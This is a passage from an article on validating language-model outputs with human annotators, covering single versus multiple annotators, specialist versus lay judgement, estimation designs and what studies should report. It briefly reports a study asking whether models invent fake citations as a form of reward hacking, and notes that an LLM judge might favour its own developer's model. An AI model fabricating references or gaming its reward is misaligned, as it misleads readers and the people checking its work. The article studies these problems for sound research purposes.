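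Koomullil didn't test Egami and Shin's full method, which might have done better because it takes the features of each text into account. But the $14.0 billion and $15.0 billion figures came from the same labels, and without the human sample there was no reason to prefer one over the other. Egami and Shin describe their method as complementary to methods that use expert labels, and it suits studies that can't get those labels.

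### Notes with more than one right answer

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some notes have no single correct label, like the one that lists a childhood rash from penicillin. Every ambiguous note is counted as a no for the bottom of the range and as a yes for the top. If 210 of 900 clear notes contain a drug reaction and another 100 notes are ambiguous, then between 21% and 31% of the 1,000 notes contain a reaction. Likewise, a model that is right on 730 of the clear notes has an accuracy between 73% and 83%. Unlike a margin of error, this range doesn't shrink as the study adds notes.

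Researchers can estimate how many notes are ambiguous without having a specialist read them all. They can start with the share of notes on which several models disagree, have a specialist check a random subset, and use the results to correct that share, as with the student's 84%. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of the notes. In a random 100, the specialist finds 5 on which the models disagreed although the codebook gives a clear answer, and 3 ambiguous notes on which they agreed. The corrected share is 12% − 5% + 3% = 10%.

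The specialist's judgement is necessary here because models also disagree when some of them lack knowledge. They might well disagree about the potassium note, even though it has a right answer. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a note as ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible. Wrongly calling a clear note ambiguous only widens the range, while overlooking an ambiguous one can make the range too narrow to contain the truth. Their basic formula also assumes the labels on the clear notes are correct, so a study with a non-specialist annotator needs to correct those labels too.

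### More notes, or more specialists per note?

Suppose specialists have time for 300 judgements. They could judge 300 notes once each, or 100 notes three times each. For estimating an average such as accuracy, judging more notes is usually better, because a second opinion on a note adds less information than a first opinion on a new one.

The table compares four designs for a model that is right on 78% of notes. The last column assumes that specialists differ in strictness, so that one specialist's estimate of the model's accuracy is typically 5 points above or below the average specialist's.

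| Design | Different notes | Margin if all specialists apply one standard | Margin if their standards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist judges 300 notes | 300 | 4.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Three specialists judge 100 different notes each | 300 | 4.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Three specialists judge the same 100 notes | 100 | 8.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Three specialists judge 30 notes in common and 70 others each | 240 | 5.2 points | 7.7 points |

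If specialists apply different standards, one specialist's margin stays near 10 points however many notes that person reads. In the grants study, the choice of reader changed the total by more than sampling error did, which suggests that these differences can be large. Three specialists who each read different notes give the smallest margin, but the researchers couldn't easily tell a strict specialist from one who got harder notes. Having the three share 30 notes widens the margin by about half a point and lets the researchers measure agreement.

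### Asking specialists smaller questions

How much a specialist has to judge at once also affects reliability. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it explained the risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time. The table shows their agreement as Randolph's kappa, which treats every possible rating as equally likely by chance.

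| What the physicians rated | Whole answer | One sentence at a time (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Explains the risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness by sentence and relevance by answer. This makes sense, because a reader can often check a factual claim on its own but can't tell whether a sentence is relevant without the rest of the answer. But the gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks, because the answers averaged about 0.97 out of 1 for correctness when physicians rated them by sentence, and Randolph's kappa is high whenever almost everything gets the same rating. Physicians who marked a random 97% of answers correct would reach a kappa of about 0.87.

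Rating by sentence changed which answers scored highest. When the physicians rated whole answers, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. When they rated each sentence, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The doctors' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and detail for correctness. If that's right, a specialist who gives one overall score per answer could make the same mistake with a wordy model.

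Rating six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Rating three random sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from six sentences. Specialists with limited time can therefore check a few sentences per answer and cover more answers than if they checked every sentence.

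Sampling sentences can't show what an answer left out. The physicians never agreed well on whether answers explained the risks, perhaps because they first had to decide which risks an answer should have mentioned. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks. A specialist could write one for each question, and a non-specialist could then check every model's answer for those risks.

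## When is one annotator enough, and what should such a study report?

Second annotators and pharmacists cost money, and some people argue that a project can often do without them. Most of these arguments assume that the one annotator is a specialist, so each needs to be re-examined when the annotator is a non-specialist like the student.

### One expert with the final say

The best-known argument for using a single annotator is on the website of Hamel Husain, a consultant on testing AI products. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), an entry in the AI Evals FAQ, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, a lawyer for legal documents or a customer service director for a support bot. Having one judge avoids disputes and delays. A team that thinks it needs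 five experts to judge one conversation may have given its product too broad a scope. The entry makes an exception for large organisations and companies that work across several fields or cultures, which may need several annotators and should then measure their agreement.

Using one judge is reasonable for a company, because the company is partly choosing its own standard. If the customer service director decides that every refund message must open with an apology, a message without one is wrong, and a second opinion wouldn't change that. One judge also applies roughly the same standard from week to week, which helps the company tell whether a new version of the product is better than the last.

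A research paper usually makes the bigger claim that the labels are right by the standard of a profession. One specialist's labels can differ a lot from that standard. In *EPPC-CARE* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), one expert on the research team marked what patients and clinicians were doing in 100 messages to each other, such as giving information about an appointment. The expert used the same codebook as the team that had produced the reference labels by consensus, but didn't see those labels. The expert matched the consensus well on broad categories, with an F1 of 87%, but F1 fell to 63% when the passage, category and subcategory all had to match.

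The researchers' model scored 66% against the consensus and 59% against the lone expert. Changing the reference shifted the score by about 7 points, more than the method's average advantage of 2.9 points over its strongest competitor.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), one board-certified reader labelled the answer options in a set of radiology questions for three kinds of danger. A second radiologist then labelled them without seeing the first reader's labels. The two agreed on whether an answer was unsafe for 79.4% of options, but on whether it was high-risk for only 59.8% and on whether it involved a contradiction for only 61.7%. By comparison, yes-or-no labels chosen by coin flip would agree about 50% of the time.

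The researchers conclude that another radiologist could reproduce the labels, which is hard to reconcile with the 59.8% figure. They also argue that the disagreement doesn't affect their main results, because those rest on one consistent reader. The same labels were used for every model, so some comparisons between models may well hold. But the share of answers that count as high-risk could be quite different with the other radiologist's labels.

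The student is in a weaker position than either of these specialists, because the argument for a benevolent dictator depends on the dictator's authority. A company can decide how its chatbot should apologise, so a non-specialist could reasonably have the final say on tone, layout, or whether an answer follows the company's template. Whether bendroflumethiazide lowers sodium is a question of fact that the company can't decide.

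### Interpretations and measurements

Some qualitative researchers object to agreement scores on principle. A researcher who reads thirty patient interviews and marks passages with codes like "fear of being a burden" is developing an interpretation. A second reader might notice something else, and neither would be wrong. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) made this case for research on how people use computers. They found agreement scores in about one in nine of the qualitative papers they sampled, and argued that such scores are often out of place, for example when researchers code to work out ideas and the codes aren't the result.

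The argument is good, but it doesn't cover validation. The student's ticks are the result, since the paper counts them and reports a percentage, and readers will assume that another careful person would get roughly the same number. Researchers who turn codes into an accuracy score or a prevalence figure are measuring something, so they need evidence that the measurement is repeatable.

A non-specialist is the right choice when the question is how ordinary people will take an answer, because specialist training can make this harder to judge. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, criticise studies that had clinicians rate whether answers were easy to understand, empathetic or suitable for patients. A lay reader can better judge whether a leaflet makes sense. One lay reader still isn't enough, because lay readers can differ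 as widely as the crowd workers in the empathy study did.

### Answers that anyone can check

The argument that applies best to non-specialists is that some outputs can be checked without expertise. Anyone can run a program's tests or search a document for a quotation. The doctoral students who matched the specialists on political texts were in a similar position because the codebook gave them most of what they needed.

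In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), one author without medical expertise checked an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, that decided whether models had answered questions about medical images correctly. The judge saw the reference answer, so it mainly had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. On 128,613 answers to questions with a fixed set of options, it agreed with a simple text-matching program 97.9% of the time. The author read 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and found that the judge was right in 91.3% of them. If that rate holds for the rest, the judge is wrong on about 9% of the disagreements, or 0.18% of all answers. This assumes that the judge is right whenever it agrees with the program, which is plausible when the answers are as short as "yes" or "left lung".

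The same author labelled 200 longer answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 96.5% of them. A non-specialist can do this fairly well, because they can learn from a dictionary that "cardiomegaly" means an enlarged heart. The result shows that the judge can recognise the reference answer, but not that the reference answer is correct. If a radiologist mislabelled an image, the judge, the program and the author will all mark a model's correct answer as wrong.

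Checking against a source also goes wrong when the annotator checks only part of the answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether models invent references because of how developers train them. An automated judge looked up each reference and determined whether it was real. To validate the judge, the lead author labelled a sample by hand without seeing its results.

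Legal references were a particular problem because a single search often confirms that a case exists without confirming the volume and page where the decision appears. The study's rules count a real case with the wrong volume as fabricated. The judge settled 48.5% of its legal verdicts after one search, compared with 31.8% and 23.1% in the other two fields, and 90% of those one-search legal verdicts were "real". The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted invented legal references. A human annotator who also stopped at the case name would confirm the judge's mistake.

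One non-specialist may be enough when the source contains the whole answer and the codebook lists every part to compare. Among the discharge notes, this applies to "Developed a rash on amoxicillin, drug stopped" but not to the potassium note. A lawyer would probably know to check the volume, but anyone can do it if the codebook lists it.

### Failing a model is easier than passing it

One non-specialist is also more useful for showing that a model is bad than for showing that it is good. Suppose the student accepts only 100 of the 200 answers. If the student accepts at least 90% of right answers, then at most 111 of the model's answers, or about 56%, can be right, however many wrong answers the student also accepted. A team that needs 90% accuracy can stop annotating and fix the model.

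The weak point is the assumption that the student rarely rejects right answers. Most of the workers who checked emissions figures rejected a correct figure when it looked wrong. A pharmacist could test the assumption by reading a random 20 of the 100 rejected answers, which takes much less time than validating the model. There is no such shortcut when the score is 84%, because the wrong answers the student accepted are mixed in with the other answers among the 168 marked correct.

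### How common is the practice?

Nobody seems to know how many studies rely on one annotator, partly because many papers don't report how many annotators they used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers described where the annotators came from for 90% of the tasks and how expert they were for 87%. They gave annotation guidelines detailed enough to reuse for only 34% of the tasks and mentioned training for only 19%.

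According to the appendix, papers stated how many annotators labelled each item for 63% of tasks between 2022 and 2025, down from 69% between 2018 and 2021. They gave the total number of annotators more often, for 68% of tasks, up from 49%. But a total of five could mean that five people labelled every item or that each labelled a fifth of them, and only the first gives any evidence of agreement. Papers named no agreement measure for 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks in the later period (58%), though a measure wouldn't have applied to some of these because they had a single annotator or involved writing text.

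Studies that use people to evaluate models leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than studies that use people to build datasets, and this gap persisted throughout the period studied. The researchers suspect that some of the evaluation papers don't disclose that their authors were the annotators. These omissions matter more as evaluation becomes more common. About half of the annotation tasks since 2022 had evaluation as a purpose.

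The audit's annotators, mostly doctoral students and professors in the field, had trouble extracting the information. They agreed on how many people had labelled each item for only 68% of the tasks they both read, and on how expert those people were for 52%. Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the categories, but vague papers must explain much of it. The audit also scores papers on how completely they report, and it leaves agreement out of the score when there was only one annotator. That is fair as a measure of reporting, but a single-annotator study could get full marks without any evidence that its labels are reliable.

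Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers in eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure something, across 50 tasks. For 30 of the tasks, researchers compared the model with human labels or survey answers, usually with several annotators, so relying on one annotator seems less common in these papers. The quality of the human labels was often unclear, because papers frequently left out the annotators' expertise and gave no agreement figures for six tasks. They reported no validation for eight tasks, and five of those eight produced data for a paper's main analysis.

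Some of the samples were tiny. In one case, people labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. A category with 2% of the posts would turn up about once in such a sample, so the comparison could provide almost no evidence of how well the model finds it.

In medicine, having too few annotators is a more common weakness than having no clinicians. Yang and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers to health questions. In 22 of them (31%), the panel had one or two members, though the review doesn't show how many had only one. Almost all the panels included clinicians. Only three consisted entirely of non-clinicians, and only one of those had one or two members. The panel was unclear in another three studies, so at most four of the 71 used a single non-clinician.

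That probably makes the field as a whole look better than it is. Yang and colleagues excluded 138 reports that focused on choosing, improving or building models, and such technical papers seem more likely to rely on a single student annotator.

Studies that use specialist annotators don't always report how well the annotators agreed. Bologna and colleagues examined 14 earlier expert-annotated studies of medical question answering and found that only four reported agreement and only one released its annotations.

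Guidelines were slow to ask for this information. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that none of four reporting guidelines for medical AI specifically covered human evaluation of language models. A newer checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, does ask about annotation, and it can bring out details that a paper might otherwise omit. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), a study of patients with a rare neurological disorder, two nurses and two neurologists set the reference labels by discussing every case together. In answering the checklist, the researchers state that the group had no written guideline and that they can't calculate agreement because nobody labelled anything alone. The group's labels therefore provide no more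 evidence of reliability than one specialist's would.

A checklist alone may not improve reporting much. The main computational linguistics conferences introduced one in 2022, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* found no substantial immediate improvement afterwards. Reporting had already been getting better, and the improvement then slowed.

### What each design can support

A study with one annotator can avoid most of the problems by describing its result accurately. *Large-Scale Large Language Model (LLM)-Assisted Report Mining for Elbow Tendon Co-occurrence Epidemiology* used trained research staff to check a model's reading of radiology reports, and a specialist radiologist settled difficult cases. Its researchers ask readers to treat the reported accuracy as agreement with that review process and note that a disagreement isn't necessarily the model's mistake.

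The table applies the same approach to the student's 84%. Each row gives the strongest claim a design can support and an example sentence stating it. The numbers are invented, and the fourth row uses the corrected figure from the larger study of 1,000 notes.

| Design | Strongest claim | The "84% accuracy" sentence, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| One non-specialist checks answers on the screen | One untrained person found most of the answers acceptable | "One author, who has no medical training, saw the model's answers and accepted 168 of 200 (84%)." |
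| One non-specialist labels blind | The model's labels usually match one untrained reader's | "The model gave the same label as one author without medical training, who labelled blind, on 84% of notes." |
| Two non-specialists label blind, then settle disagreements | The model's labels usually match those that untrained readers agree on | "The model matched two students' final labels on 84% of notes. The students agreed with each other on 89% before discussion." |
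| One non-specialist checks everything and a specialist judges a random subset | An estimate of accuracy by that specialist's standard | "A student accepted 84% of answers. After correction against one pharmacist's verdicts on 100 random notes, we estimate that 78% are right, plus or minus 6 points." |
| One specialist labels blind | The model's labels usually match one specialist's | "The model gave the same label as one pharmacist on 84% of notes. We did not measure how often a second pharmacist would agree." |
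| Several specialists label blind and an independent specialist adjudicates | Accuracy by a standard that the specialists largely share | "The model was 84% accurate against labels from two pharmacists, who agreed on 91% of notes. A third pharmacist settled the rest." |

Only the last two rows could be read as ordinary accuracy claims, and only the last uses "accurate" without qualification. Even that claim is about what the notes describe, not what happened to the patients.

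The rows aren't a strict ranking, because whether two students or one pharmacist would produce better labels depends on how many of the notes require knowledge of pharmacology.

Many studies don't match any single row exactly. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two authors who were not legal professionals checked labels about which official rules applied to invented applications. They worked blind and split the items, with some checked by both. On one question, how two rules relate to each other, they agreed on 13 of the 15 shared items (87%, kappa 0.70). One more disagreement would have lowered agreement to 80%. A third author settled the disagreements without seeing the answer key, but had also led the work that produced the first version of the labels. The design is close to the third row, but the adjudicator was less independent than one would like.

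*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three senior law students, supervised by legal experts, to assess a model's reasoning about human rights cases. Its researchers point out that the students aren't independent legal experts. The students had relevant training, so their labels deserve more trust than the third row suggests, but the result still measures agreement with supervised students.

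### What to report

Most of what readers need costs nothing to provide, because the researchers already have it. A study that validates a model with human labels should report:

- how many people judged each item, what training they had in the field, and whether any of them wrote the paper or built the system;
- whether they saw the model's answer before deciding, and what else they could consult;
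- the full codebook, with any rules that changed after the annotators had seen outputs;
- how the researchers chose the sample, how many items the model labelled altogether, and how many the annotators skipped;
- the counts behind each percentage, as they stood before any discussion or second look;
- any measurement of the annotators' own errors, or a plain statement that there is none;
- for an LLM judge, the exact model, prompt and settings, how the researchers validated it, and whether it comes from the same developer as the model under test.

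The law study illustrates the last point. Its researchers tested GPT-5.4 and used GPT-5.5 as one of three judges. They disclose that OpenAI made both models and report each judge's results separately so that readers can look for favouritism.

The student's paper could cover the most important of these points in a few sentences:

> One author, a computer science student with no medical training, judged all 200 answers with the model's answer visible. Nobody with medical training reviewed these judgements, and we did not measure how often a second person would agree with them. The student may have misjudged notes in which a test result is the only sign of a drug reaction, and we do not know how many such notes there are.

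The last sentence is the most useful because a reader who knows that test results are the weak spot can look at those notes first or avoid using the model on them. "We had only one annotator" is true of many studies and doesn't help a reader decide what to do.

### Two limitation statements

*Adapt or Calibrate?* describes its annotator as a non-expert, one of the authors, who worked blind, and adds that "no clinician reviewed the labels". Every result in the study depends on the judge that this one person checked, so the limitation affects all of them. Because the paper discloses this, readers know that errors only a clinician would recognize may have gone unnoticed.

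Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had far better resources for *M3CoTBench*, a benchmark that tests how models reason step by step about medical images. GPT-4o wrote the questions, three other models answered them, and an experienced doctor settled any differences and reviewed the whole set. Medically trained students and specialists then corrected the model-drafted reasoning steps. The researchers report no agreement scores, but write that the review of the questions "ensures high accuracy and reliability of the dataset".

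The procedure probably produced better labels than one non-expert could, but describing it doesn't show how good the labels are. The doctors were reviewing drafts, so they may have accepted some wording that they wouldn't have written themselves, and nobody can say how often without independent labels for at least a small sample. *Adapt or Calibrate?* used a weaker annotator, but its statement is more useful because readers know how much to discount its figures.

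*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that although the lead author labelled blind, "blindness is not independence", and concedes that its protocol is the weaker one. As a remedy, it proposes that a second person relabel the citations the lead author has already checked. This wouldn't change anything the study set out to estimate, and anyone with the sample and the codebook could do it.
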